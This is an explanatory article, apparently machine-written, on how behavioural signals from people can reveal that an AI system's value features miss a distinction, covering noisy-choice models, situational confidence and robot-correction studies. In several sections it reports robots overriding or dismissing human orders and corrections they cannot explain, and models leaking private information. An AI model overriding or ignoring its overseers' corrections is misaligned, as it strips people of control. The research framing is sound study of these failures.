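# Indirect behavioral signals that an AI's value concepts are missing a distinction

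## What it means for an AI's value concepts to miss a distinction

Many AI systems judge outcomes as well as predict them. A household robot scores possible arm paths before it moves, a chatbot's training depends on scores for its candidate replies, and an assistant with access to someone's messages has to weigh whether to share a piece of news. Each system judges outcomes using a limited set of features and categories, called its value concepts. These concepts are missing a distinction when they don't capture a difference that people care about, so that the system treats as equal two cases that people treat as unequal. The system may still be confident, because nothing in its evaluation registers the difference. Researchers in robotics, statistics and machine learning have therefore looked for indirect signs of such gaps in the behaviour of the people who teach, correct or evaluate the system.

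Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) repeat a standard example in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. A sweeping robot earns reward for the amount of dust it collects, so its best plan is to tip the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again. The robot measures collected dust quite accurately, but its evaluation has no concept of added dust or of a clean house.

### Features, evaluations and noisy choices

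A feature is a measured aspect of a case that the system can use in its evaluation. For a case x, φ(x) is the list of its feature values. The simplest evaluation is a weighted sum of them, R(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this form for a robot that has to infer what a person wants from the person's orders. Learning someone's values then means estimating the weights θ. The system's hypothesis space is the set of all evaluations it can express by weighting or combining its features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on robots that learn rewards from human teaching, still uses the weighted sum and assumes a list of candidate features from the start, whether a designer wrote the list, a network learned it or a language model supplied it.

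For chatbots, the evaluation is usually a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score outputs and then guides the training of another model. The reward model learns to compute its features from the text, rather than having them written by hand, and its hypothesis space is whatever it can express by combining those features.

To get from human behaviour to weights, a system needs some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people choose better options more often, but not always. For a choice between a and b,

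P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(a) − R(b)))).

If β is 1 and a is better by one unit, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks a; if a is better by three units, 95%. The number β sets how consistent people are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come ever closer to always picking the better option. (Conventions differ: Milli and colleagues divide by β, so that in their formulas a large value means randomness.)

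This formula can be derived in several ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) assumes that each option has a true utility, which people perceive with a random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the exponential form follows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) assumes that a person settles for a reward within some margin of the best, and assumes as little else as possible; the wider the margin, the lower the β. Neither derivation shows that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to other plausible models of noisy choice and argues that inferring human values accurately requires a richer account of human limitations. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) confirms that the formula is still standard in training on human feedback. Practitioners commonly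 fix β in advance as a measure of how noisy people's choices are in general.

A model with a noise term treats as noise whatever its features φ cannot explain. If people respond consistently to something outside φ, the model represents their responses as careless errors.

### The definition, and an example

A system misses a distinction when there are two cases x and x' with φ(x) = φ(x') to which people give different values.

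Any evaluation computed from φ must give x and x' the same score, whether it is a weighted sum or a more complex function of the same features. A more flexible formula therefore does not help, and neither does more data of the same kind. Because R(x) = R(x'), the noisy-choice formula predicts an even split when someone has to choose between x and x', whatever the weights and the value of β. If nine people in ten prefer x, the model still predicts 50%.

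The clause about people's values is essential because every useful set of features ignores most differences. An evaluation of kitchen safety, for example, doesn't need to include the colour of the tiles. Bobu and colleagues ask for a representation that captures everything relevant to the person's objective and nothing else. Leaving out a relevant feature can do more harm than including an irrelevant one. In 2017, Milli and colleagues ran simulations comparing robots that estimated how much weight a person gives each feature with a robot that followed every order. Robots with superfluous features still outperformed the obedient robot, but robots that lacked features could do worse than it did, and they overrode orders too often.

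For a neural network, the equation φ(x) = φ(x') is an idealisation, since two different texts will rarely produce exactly the same internal numbers. It can be taken to mean that the difference between those numbers is too small, or too mixed with other information, to change the score. Exact equality does occur when a designer has written the list of features, or when the relevant fact never reaches the model.

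Suppose an assistant handles a user's correspondence and decides what to pass on to the user's family. It evaluates each disclosure on two features, whether it is true and whether it would be useful to the person who receives it. Disclosures that do well on both include news that a cousin has changed jobs, a flight lands at six, or an aunt is going into hospital. One in ten of all such disclosures would reveal something the user heard in confidence. People object to 90% of the disclosures that break a confidence and to 5% of the others.

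The difference between the two groups lies in how the news reached the user, and hardly at all in its content. Philosophers and computer scientists who work with the theory of contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, would say that the groups differ in their transmission principle, the terms on which information passes from one person to another. The assistant has no feature for that. It sees a single class of true and useful disclosures, with an objection rate of

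0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5% = 13.5%.

So the assistant predicts a 13.5% chance of an objection each time, and over many disclosures 13.5% do draw one. It is well calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a certain probability happen with about that frequency. But it is wrong about every case, because its estimate is 76.5 percentage points too low for a confidence and 8.5 points too high for anything else. If the rule is to withhold whatever would probably cause an objection, the assistant withholds nothing. In a thousand disclosures it breaks a hundred confidences, which produce 90 of the 135 objections.

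Statisticians call this kind of error grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a cancer test that gives a group of people a 60% risk, which is correct on average, although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup do. The paper splits a classifier's total error into a part due to poor calibration, a part due to real randomness in the outcome, and the grouping loss, which comes from lumping unlike cases together. The average squared error of the assistant's prediction is about 0.117 per disclosure. None of this comes from poor calibration, and 0.052 comes from randomness. The remaining 0.065, more than half, is grouping loss, which a calibration test doesn't detect and which would vanish if the assistant could tell confidences from other news. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also found grouping loss in the image and language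 networks of 2022, especially on data unlike those the networks had trained on.

### Faults that look similar

Suppose the assistant did have a feature for confidentiality but gave it too little weight. It would still pass on secrets, and the family would still complain. But here φ(x) and φ(x') differ, so the hypothesis space contains a better evaluation, and ordinary feedback moves the weight towards it. Sometimes the available feedback isn't enough to determine a weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for this situation. A feature that people consistently care about varies little from one demonstration to the next, while one that the demonstrations leave open varies widely, so the robot identifies the features that vary and asks for demonstrations that address them. The method considers only features already on the robot's list, so the robot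 cannot ask about a missing one.

A false belief about the facts is a separate problem. An assistant with the right feature and the right weight will still reveal a secret if it thinks the news is already public. Correcting that belief fixes the problem without changing how the assistant evaluates the situation.

The assistant's concept of a "useful disclosure" is missing a distinction, which is also different from being vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls a term vague when it has borderline cases, as "tall" does, and general when it covers several kinds of thing, as "child" covers boys and girls. A competent judge hesitates over borderline cases, and that hesitation gives some warning. The assistant's cases are not borderline, since an aunt's secret, for example, is clearly both true and useful. A missing distinction is much closer to what the entry calls hidden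 generality. A South African girl who says that no elephant can be domesticated becomes less sure when she hears that Asia has another species. Her word "elephant" had always covered two kinds, but she had no reason to hesitate until somebody told her so.

The hardest case to separate is one in which the system can describe a distinction, or at least represents it somewhere, but does not use it when it evaluates. Any current language model can explain why one should keep a confidence. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) examines whether four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters internally represent the distinction between appropriate and inappropriate disclosures. A linear classifier using only the models' internal activations separated the two almost perfectly on the researchers' own templates, but scored at most 0.84 on an independent benchmark, where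 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet when one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, played a character in 200 social scenarios, half of which called for discretion, it disclosed private information in 42.5% of them. The figure fell to 5% when the researchers pushed the model's activations along directions they had found for the type of information, the recipient and the transmission principle. A classifier can detect a distinction in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it, so the drop to 5% is better evidence that the model represented the distinction but that it had too little influence on the model's behavior.

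Larger systems show a similar gap. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-30B recognised privacy norms well when asked but leaked images in over 90% of the cases where it should have shared none. OpenAI's GPT-5 leaked them in 56.9% of those cases.

A system that represents a distinction but does not use it draws much the same complaints as a system that lacks the distinction, because in both cases the evaluation that governs action treats x and x' the same. The repairs differ. A represented distinction has to be connected to the evaluation, and an investigator who knows what to look for can find it inside the model, whereas a missing one has to come from somewhere else. With familiar matters like confidentiality, a present-day language model will more often have the connection problem, so the two-feature assistant is a deliberately simple case.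 Distinctions are more likely to be missing with hand-written features, with reward models that receive only part of the context, and in situations that nobody has a word for yet.

### Why ordinary uncertainty does not reveal the gap

A system that tracks its own uncertainty can still fail to notice that something is wrong. Such systems usually use Bayesian updating. They start with a probability for each hypothesis, multiply it by the probability that hypothesis gives to the observed data, and rescale the results to sum to one. The rescaling can hide a poor fit. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable, and the data have a probability of one in ten thousand under one and one in a million under the other. Both explain the data badly, but after rescaling, the better one has a probability of 99%.

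*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in robots. Methods that maintain uncertainty over objectives estimate which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. In one example, a person pushes a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's hypothesis space contains nothing about distance to the table, so a standard method treats the push as evidence about some other objective.

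More data make matters worse, in a sense that one can state exactly. According to a result set out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), after n observations the probability of a hypothesis θ is roughly proportional to

p(θ) · e^(−n(d(θ) − d*)),

where p(θ) is its starting probability, d(θ) measures how far its predictions lie from the true distribution of the data, and d* is the smallest such distance that any available hypothesis achieves. Only the difference d(θ) − d* appears in the formula. If the best hypothesis is a poor one, d* is large, but it is equally large for every competitor and drops out of the comparison. Probability piles up on the nearest available approximation, at an exponential rate, however far that is from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a result of the same kind for very flexible models.

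After a thousand disclosures, the assistant estimates the objection rate at 13.5%, give or take about 1.1 percentage points. After a hundred thousand, the margin is about 0.1 points. The assistant is then nearly certain of the rate, even though no disclosure it will ever make has a 13.5% chance of drawing an objection.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same problem with coins. A model that predicts heads with 50% probability may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases, and the prediction alone does not show which. The paper also tests common methods of estimating uncertainty on a problem whose true pattern was finer than the methods assumed. With a large training set, both a collection of separately trained networks and a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method, gave wrong answers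 with high confidence.

Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", is an obvious remedy but a difficult one. To update on it, the system needs to know how probable the data are if it is true, and a hypothesis with no content does not determine that probability. Even if the system had that probability, *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* warns, the catch-all would substantially affect all the other probabilities. Economists ran into a related difficulty in modeling unawareness. In their standard model, an agent who does not know something always knows that they do not know it, and a theorem by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini seemed to show that no model of this kind could represent a person to whom a possibility had never occurred. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes this reading of the theorem and argues that two out of three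 notions of awareness fit the standard models well enough. This dispute is about what the models can represent, and it does not give an agent a way to discover what it is unaware of.

In practice, statisticians check a fitted model by using it to simulate data and seeing whether the real data look like the simulations. This can work well, depending on what they compare. If each of the assistant's disclosures receives one judgment, and the record holds only truth, usefulness and whether somebody objected, the model will pass the check. Such a record looks exactly like one from a world in which people object at random to 13.5% of true and useful disclosures, so no statistical method can tell the two worlds apart from that record alone.

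### Why the signals come from people

Inspecting the assistant's concepts does not reveal the missing distinction either. Its concepts of truth and usefulness may both work perfectly, and a list of the concepts it has would not show that another is missing. Even when researchers can read a network's internal activations, they have to know which distinction they are looking for. Wang and colleagues, for example, began with 500 matched pairs of cases that they had built to differ in recipient and transmission principle.

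People respond to the distinction even if no one has named it, so their behaviour can carry traces of it. Proposals for detecting a missing distinction use three kinds of trace. The first is feedback, such as choices, corrections or demonstrations, that is improbable under every evaluation in the system's hypothesis space. A system can register this as low situational confidence, meaning it estimates that even its best hypothesis explains the input poorly. The second is a human reaction that the system failed to predict, as when an aunt is furious over news that the system scored as true and useful. The third is disagreement among evaluators that the system's features do not explain. This may arise because the evaluators respond to hidden context, which affects their judgments but never reaches the model.

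## Human feedback that no weighting of the model's features can fit

The assistant's record of objections doesn't reveal the missing distinction, because a flat rate of 13.5% fits it well. But the same user could give feedback that no weighting of truth and usefulness can fit. Suppose the user's aunt has told them in confidence that she is going into hospital. A cousin writes to ask how she is, and the assistant drafts three replies. The accurate draft names the hospital and the day. The garbled draft gets both wrong but still reveals the hospital stay. The discreet draft suggests that the cousin ring her for a chat. The accurate draft scores 1 on both truth and usefulness, and the garbled draft scores −1 on both. The discreet draft scores 0 on both, because it asserts nothing and doesn't help anyone much. The user tells the assistant to send the discreet draft.

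No weights on truth and usefulness justify that order. If the two weights sum to more than zero, the accurate draft scores highest. If they sum to less than zero, the garbled one does, and if they sum to exactly zero, all three drafts tie. Milli and colleagues use these three pairs of numbers, without the story, as an example of an order to take a dominated action, which is one that no choice of weights makes the best. A robot that acts on its own estimate of a person's weights will never carry out such an order, however long it has been learning from that person.

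Adding a third feature, whether the draft keeps the aunt's confidence, makes it possible to fit the feedback. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, the discreet draft scores highest.

| Draft | Truth | Usefulness | Keeps the confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Discreet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Garbled | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

People sometimes make mistakes, so one such choice proves little. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, the two-feature assistant gives the discreet draft a probability of 1/(e^s + 1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of the two weights. This is at most one third, which it reaches only when the weights cancel out. With the third feature and the weights above, the probability is 71%. If the user makes the same choice in ten such situations, the probability of the whole series is about one in 59,000 under the best two-feature explanation and about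 one in 33 under the three-feature explanation. The best two-feature explanation is also odd, because it implies that the user is indifferent between the drafts despite picking the discreet one every time.

Even a long series of dominated orders does not prove that a feature is missing, because the weighted sum may be too rigid a formula. A user who liked replies to be middling in both truth and usefulness would give the same orders, and a formula that rewarded scores near zero would fit them with the two original features. A more flexible formula can separate the three drafts because they differ on those features, but it cannot separate two cases with identical feature values.

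### A test on the first few orders

Milli and colleagues studied when a robot should follow orders and when it should act on its own estimate of what the person wants. In their model, a person orders an action in each round, and the robot either carries it out or takes another action that it scores higher. People make mistakes, so a robot with the right features can do better than one that always obeys. The more erratic the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding mistakes, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

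All of this depends on the robot having the right features. Orders that serve a missing feature look like mistakes, so the simulated robots that lacked features overrode too many orders. Robots with extra features obeyed more often than a robot with exactly the right ones. One reason is that with a single feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so no weighting would justify ordering the other eight out of ten. With more features, more actions can be best under some weighting, so fewer orders look unjustifiable.

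The paper turns this into a test for missing features, using a maximum-likelihood learner, which picks the weights that make the orders it has seen most probable. After a single order, the learner can scale up any weights that favour the ordered action until the formula gives that action a probability above one half. (The paper caps the size of the weights, since otherwise the likelihood would keep rising with scale and no best estimate would exist.) A maximum-likelihood learner therefore obeys its first order whenever some weights justify it. A Bayesian learner may refuse a justifiable first order because of its prior beliefs, so its refusal would be much weaker evidence that features are missing.

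The test runs as follows:

1. The robot obeys the first B orders, whatever they are.
2. For each of these orders, it works out in the background what a maximum-likelihood learner would have done if that order had been its first.
3. It calculates the share of the B rounds in which the learner would have followed the order.
4. If the share is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, the robot goes on obeying. Otherwise it begins to act on its own estimate of the person's weights.

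A robot with the right features should find a share close to one if dominated orders are rare. (The paper has "undominated" here, apparently by mistake, since the argument requires the opposite.) Milli and colleagues give no value for ε. With ten trial orders, the share moves in steps of a tenth, so if ε is below 0.1, one unjustifiable order is enough to keep the robot obedient permanently.

The simulations used ten actions, ten features and ten trial orders, with random weights and feature values. When features were missing, the robot with the test earned more than the same robot without it, and when none were missing, the two did equally well. The human was a program that chose according to the noisy-choice formula, so the result shows that the test can work if people behave as the formula assumes.

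The same geometry means that the test detects a large shortage of features relative to the number of actions but can miss a single absent feature completely. Ten randomly placed actions with nine or more features form the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, and each action is the best one under some set of weights. A robot with nine of the ten relevant features could therefore justify each order taken singly, and its share would stay at one.

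Checking several orders together is a stricter test than checking each one separately. Suppose one order makes sense only if the person values truth more than usefulness, and another only if the person values usefulness more. Some set of weights can justify each order, but no single set can justify both. A method that fits all the feedback with one set of weights can detect this conflict.

### Situational confidence

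In 2020 Bobu and colleagues proposed such a method, for robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections. It reinterprets β, which is again high for consistent choices and zero for random ones. (The β of 2 in Milli and colleagues' simulations, where the scale is inverted, corresponds to one half here.)

Suppose a person guides a robot's arm along a path ξ to show how to do a task. The probability of that path, given weights θ, is

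P(ξ | θ, β) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Σ e^(βR(ξ′)),

where R is the evaluation with weights θ, and the sum runs over all the paths ξ′ that the person could have chosen. (The paper works with costs instead of rewards, which reverses the sign.) Most methods fix β and estimate only θ. Bobu and colleagues estimate the two together. They start with a probability b(θ, β) for every combination and update it after each demonstration:

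b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) · b(θ, β).

A high β makes the demonstrated path more probable if it is close to the best one under θ, but almost impossible if it is poor under θ. A poor path has a reasonable probability only when β is low. A low estimate of β for some θ therefore means that θ can explain the demonstration only if the person was choosing almost at random. The estimate serves as the robot's situational confidence.

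This works only if the weight vector has a fixed length. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, because the formula contains only their product. Without a fixed length, the robot could explain a puzzling demonstration by shrinking the weights and leaving β high. Bobu and colleagues therefore set the length to one, meaning the squared weights add up to one, so that only β measures consistency.

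The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every θ. It can then stop and ask the person what they meant. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot raise such a flag because it only compares hypotheses with one another. If β is zero for every θ, all paths are equally probable under every θ, so the demonstration does not change the robot's beliefs about the weights.

In the example of the three drafts, if the assistant has features only for truth and usefulness, an order to send the discreet draft is most probable at β = 0 for any fixed weights that don't cancel out. If the assistant also has a feature for confidentiality, some weights make the discreet draft the best, and under those weights the order becomes more probable as β rises.

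The formula also cannot detect the case that defines a missing distinction. It predicts an even split between x and x′ at every β, so observing a choice between them doesn't change the estimate of β, even if nine people in ten prefer x. Situational confidence falls only when a missing feature leads people to accept something worse on the features the system has, as when the user gives up truth and usefulness to protect the aunt. To notice a lopsided preference between x and x′, the system would have to compare the observed split with the predicted even split. If people were choosing at random, at least nine choices out of ten would go to x only about 1% of the time.

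Calculating the joint update exactly is impractical for a robot arm because it has a vast number of possible paths. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues approximated the update with 1,500 sampled paths, 19 weight vectors and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. They suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set the threshold, because only the relative size of β is meaningful.

### Demonstrations of a known and an unknown preference

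Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed JACO arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's hypothesis space had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers told participants what to care about, which let the researchers know in each case whether the robot had the relevant feature.

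In one condition, people were supposed to keep the coffee away from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations led to high situational confidence, with most of the probability on the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the researchers pooled all 12, the method still found the correct weights, but the two careless demonstrations lowered the most probable β to about 1, compared with about 100 for a good single demonstration. A threshold that suits single demonstrations may therefore not suit pooled ones.

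In another condition, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. In the one demonstration that the paper examines individually, the probability spread across all the weights and concentrated at the lowest values of β. Pooling all 12 demonstrations made this pattern clearer. The method predicts this outcome when a feature is missing, but it did not occur when people started from a different position, where keeping the cup away from their bodies often meant keeping it away from the laptop too.

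Low confidence can also arise when no feature is missing. The robot had a feature for distance to the table, but its formula differed from people's idea of staying close to the table. The formula added up the distances at every point along the path, so the best path went straight down and then ran just above the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them. After a single demonstration of this kind, no weights clearly fit best, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations together to identify the right weights with reasonably high confidence.

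### Pushes that make the robot learn the wrong thing

A demonstration is a complete path, but people often correct a robot with a single push while it is working. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) developed a faster method for such corrections, which the 2020 paper adopts. The 2018 paper describes a person who pushes the robot's arm away from her body and happens to lower the cup as well. A robot with a feature for distance to the table, but none for distance to people, infers that she wants the cup lower and moves it closer to the table for the rest of the task. Because of the missing feature, the robot fails to learn what she wanted and also changes something she was content with.

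The method looks at how efficient the push was. The robot works out how the push changed its features, and then finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If u is the actual push and u* the gentlest one, the estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, λ is a constant that sets how much people mind effort, and ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down, and the two terms will be close. Suppose instead that the person pushes mostly sideways, with a squared effort of 10, when a downward push with a squared effort of 2 would have lowered the cup just as much. The excess is 8. For a nearly straight push with an excess of 0.5, the estimate would be 16 times as high.

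The robot then converts β̂ into a rough probability p that its features explain the push, and multiplies the ordinary change in the weights by p, so a fully explained push has its full effect and an unexplained one has none. To make the conversion, the robot needs examples of explained and unexplained pushes, which the researchers collected from 12 people who had not taken part in the demonstrations. Each person pushed the arm once during a task, to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The researchers then estimated β̂ for each push several times, giving the robot a different subset of the features each time, so that the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another.

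Explained pushes had significantly higher estimates (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes clustered near zero, while explained ones varied widely, presumably because some people pushed more efficiently than others. But the test compares averages, and a robot has to judge individual pushes. Whether a feature was present accounted for only about 2% of the relevant variation in the estimates (partial eta squared of about 0.02). A difference of that size is detectable across many analyses, but a robot could still easily misjudge any one push. The recordings also confirmed the danger that motivated the method. Even unexplained pushes changed the features that the robot did have by a non-negligible amount, and an ordinary learner would have learned from those changes.

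Another study tested what happens when the robot uses these estimates as it learns. In a two-by-two design, it compared the new method with one that learns fully from every push, in tasks where the robot either had or lacked the feature that people wanted to correct. Twelve participants, ten with technical backgrounds, corrected an arm that carried a cup too high above the table or at the wrong angle. Before each task, they saw the wrong path and the right one. When the feature was missing, the researchers also asked them to undo any unwanted changes their corrections caused.

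The main measure was regret, the difference between the feature values of the path the robot took and those of the ideal path. When the robot lacked the feature, the new method produced significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and the weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure, but with only 12 people, this is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

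Participants noticed the reduction in unintended learning. They rated the new method better on questions about whether they had to undo corrections and whether the robot changed things that were already right (F(1, 7) = 9.15, reported p = 0.0046). Those degrees of freedom would give a p of about 0.02, so one of the figures is probably a misprint, but the result would be significant either way. Ratings of whether the robot completed the task as participants wanted, or understood how they wanted it done, did not differ significantly. This is to be expected of a method that prevents wrong learning, because a robot without a feature for the angle of a cup cannot learn to hold the cup upright, however well it recognises that it has misunderstood a push.

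The robot of Milli and colleagues responds to signs of a missing feature by obeying the person. For assistive robots, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to dismiss a correction the robot cannot explain and carry on with the task. This protects the robot's learned weights. But the person who pushed the arm away from her body had a reason, and a robot that dismisses the push goes on doing what she objected to. The robot could instead stop and ask her when it estimates that its features cannot explain the push.

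### Larger hypothesis spaces

All of these experiments used a handful of features and tasks in which a robot moved a cup. The experimenters assigned the preferences, which let them check the answers but removed much of the vagueness and inconsistency of people's real preferences at home. They also created the missing features by leaving familiar ones out of the robot's list. This is a sensible way to test a detector, but calibrating it also depends on knowing what the robot's features leave out, because the robot needs pushes that somebody has already labelled as unexplained to learn to recognize others.

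Bobu and colleagues think the size of the hypothesis space is perhaps their method's biggest limitation. The more evaluations a system can express, the more likely it is that one of them fits any given input reasonably well, and the system then treats the small remaining misfit as noise. They expect that a large and varied set of inputs would eventually rule out every wrong hypothesis, since each input might fit some evaluation without any single evaluation fitting them all. Their experiments do not show how many inputs this would take. Their method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

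The variety of demonstrations matters as much as their number. A handful from different starting positions may rule out a wrong hypothesis that fits a thousand from the same position. It is hard to predict which inputs would rule out wrong hypotheses for a large neural network, which can adjust its features as well as its weights. None of the robot experiments tested such a network.

### Later work with robots

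*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applied situational confidence to robots that assist a person who is steering them. The robot has a list of things the person might be trying to do, such as reaching for a particular object. It guesses which one applies and blends its own movements with the person's. If the person is trying to do something that isn't on the list, the robot pulls towards the wrong goal.

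Their robot estimates β separately for each known task, from how much worse the person's movement so far is than the best movement for that task. The person's share of control is 1/β̂, where β̂ is the estimate for the most likely task, capped at full control. When a test movement headed for a goal the robot did not know, the estimates stayed low and the person would have kept full control. A method based on ordinary probabilities took away all of the person's control. One known goal fitted the movement badly, but better than the other did, so its probability quickly approached 1 after rescaling.

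Eleven people then tried the system with a simulated arm. For tasks missing from the robot's list, they made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) than with an earlier blending method, which based its level of help on the distance to the predicted goal. They did about as well as with no help, which is the best result to expect when the robot detects that it cannot help. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very clumsy operator attempting a known task could look like someone attempting a new one.

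A feature the robot has already learned can also stop working in a new environment. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier detectors did not distinguish this failure from a missing feature. A robot that treats both cases as missing features keeps adding new ones, and the more it has, the more easily an accidental correlation can explain the next correction.

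Researchers have begun to use language models to automate the next step, proposing what the missing feature might be. The method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) infers that a feature is missing when the robot's learned evaluation fails to reproduce the path a person demonstrated. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, then suggests a feature that could explain the difference. In a real home, a person would ideally judge whether the robot's behaviour is now right. In the simulated experiments, however, the program decided whether to continue by comparing the two paths on the true features, including those the robot was supposed to be missing. The simulations therefore test whether a language model can name a missing feature once an outside check has found that one is missing. They give little evidence about whether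 the robot could have found that out from the demonstrations alone.

Two papers from 2026 address the related problem of features that people's teaching leaves undetermined. Merker and colleagues say demonstrations have gaps partly because demonstrating takes effort, and people may neglect a feature that is physically hard to show or that overloads their attention. They recovered people's preferences better by asking for demonstrations aimed at the neglected features than by asking at random. *Asking Smarter Questions* detects neglected features in the same way and uses the results to correct the robot's starting beliefs and to direct people's attention when the robot asks them to compare options. Both methods work only with features already on the robot's list, so neither replaces a test for feedback that no weighting of those features can fit.

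### Comparisons that no scores can fit

Reward models for chatbots learn largely from comparisons, in which people choose the better of two replies. No reward model can fit these choices if people prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whatever features it uses, a reward model gives each reply a single score, and A's score can't be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability of such a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of possible replies grows.

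Adding another feature of the replies can resolve the case of the discreet draft but not a cycle, because the evaluation would still produce one number per reply. A cycle may arise because people use different criteria for different pairs, or because a dataset mixes several people whose preferences are each consistent. In the second case, the distinction that matters is between the evaluators. If one person ranks the replies A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A.

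*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model with a preference model that can fit cycles, in which people prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. The preference model scores pairs of replies instead of single replies. The score of A against B is the opposite of the score of B against A, but scores for different pairs don't have to fit a single ranking. This allows the preference model to fit more feedback, but it also removes a warning sign that a distinction is missing, because the looser formula improves the fit without anyone having to find out what people were responding to.

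Choices can fail to fit the noisy-choice formula even without a cycle. In that formula, the difference in value between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no scores reproduce all three percentages, even though the order of the replies is consistent. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether a set of comparisons conforms to this formula, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, because the model's predictions and guarantees cannot be trusted if the data break its assumptions.

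A test of this kind gives each reply its own free score without using features, so it can help locate a fault. Suppose people choose between the three drafts many times, and their choices match scores of 1, 2 and −1. The noisy-choice model then fits, so any remaining misfit must come from how the assistant computes scores from truth and usefulness. Either the formula is too rigid or a feature is missing. If free scores don't fit either, adding a new feature of the drafts will not be enough.

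Statisticians can also measure how much worse a model of comparisons performs without a particular variable. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) simulates data that depend on two variables, then compares the correct model with one that omits the second variable and one that omits both. It measures fit by how well each model ranks the competitors, and its motivating example is home advantage in sport. This kind of comparison can confirm that a suspected distinction matters, but it can't reveal an unsuspected one, because the researcher must already have the second variable to build the correct model.

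The test with free scores can be run without guessing which distinction is missing, but people have to judge the same replies repeatedly. If every comparison in a dataset involves two new replies, no two judgments can contradict each other, and a sufficiently flexible reward model can fit them all.

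## When a related feature explains the feedback and hides the gap

Suppose the assistant that drafts replies to the cousin has one more feature, the brevity of a message. The discreet draft is a single line, and the other two are long because they explain the hospital stay. Brevity is then 1 for the discreet draft and 0 for the others, the same values as confidentiality. If the assistant gives brevity the weight of 2 that confidentiality should have, it explains the user's ten choices of the discreet draft as well as it would if it had the confidentiality feature. The probability of those choices is about one in 33 instead of one in 59,000. But the assistant has learned that the user likes short messages, not that the user values confidentiality.

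Masking happens when a system lacks a feature but has a correlated one that explains the feedback, so no misfit shows. It is the main reason why tests that look for feedback the system cannot fit will miss a gap, because the features of real cases seldom vary independently.

The mistake shows when brevity and discretion favor different replies. "She's in St Mary's from Tuesday" is true, useful and short, so it scores 3. A long, chatty reply that never mentions the hospital scores 0. Suppose the user faces that choice in one situation out of ten and picks the chatty reply over two short ones that give the secret away. Under the brevity explanation, that choice has a probability of 4%, and the whole series about one in 550. So even with a clear counterexample, the series looks about a hundred times more probable than it did before the assistant had a feature for brevity.

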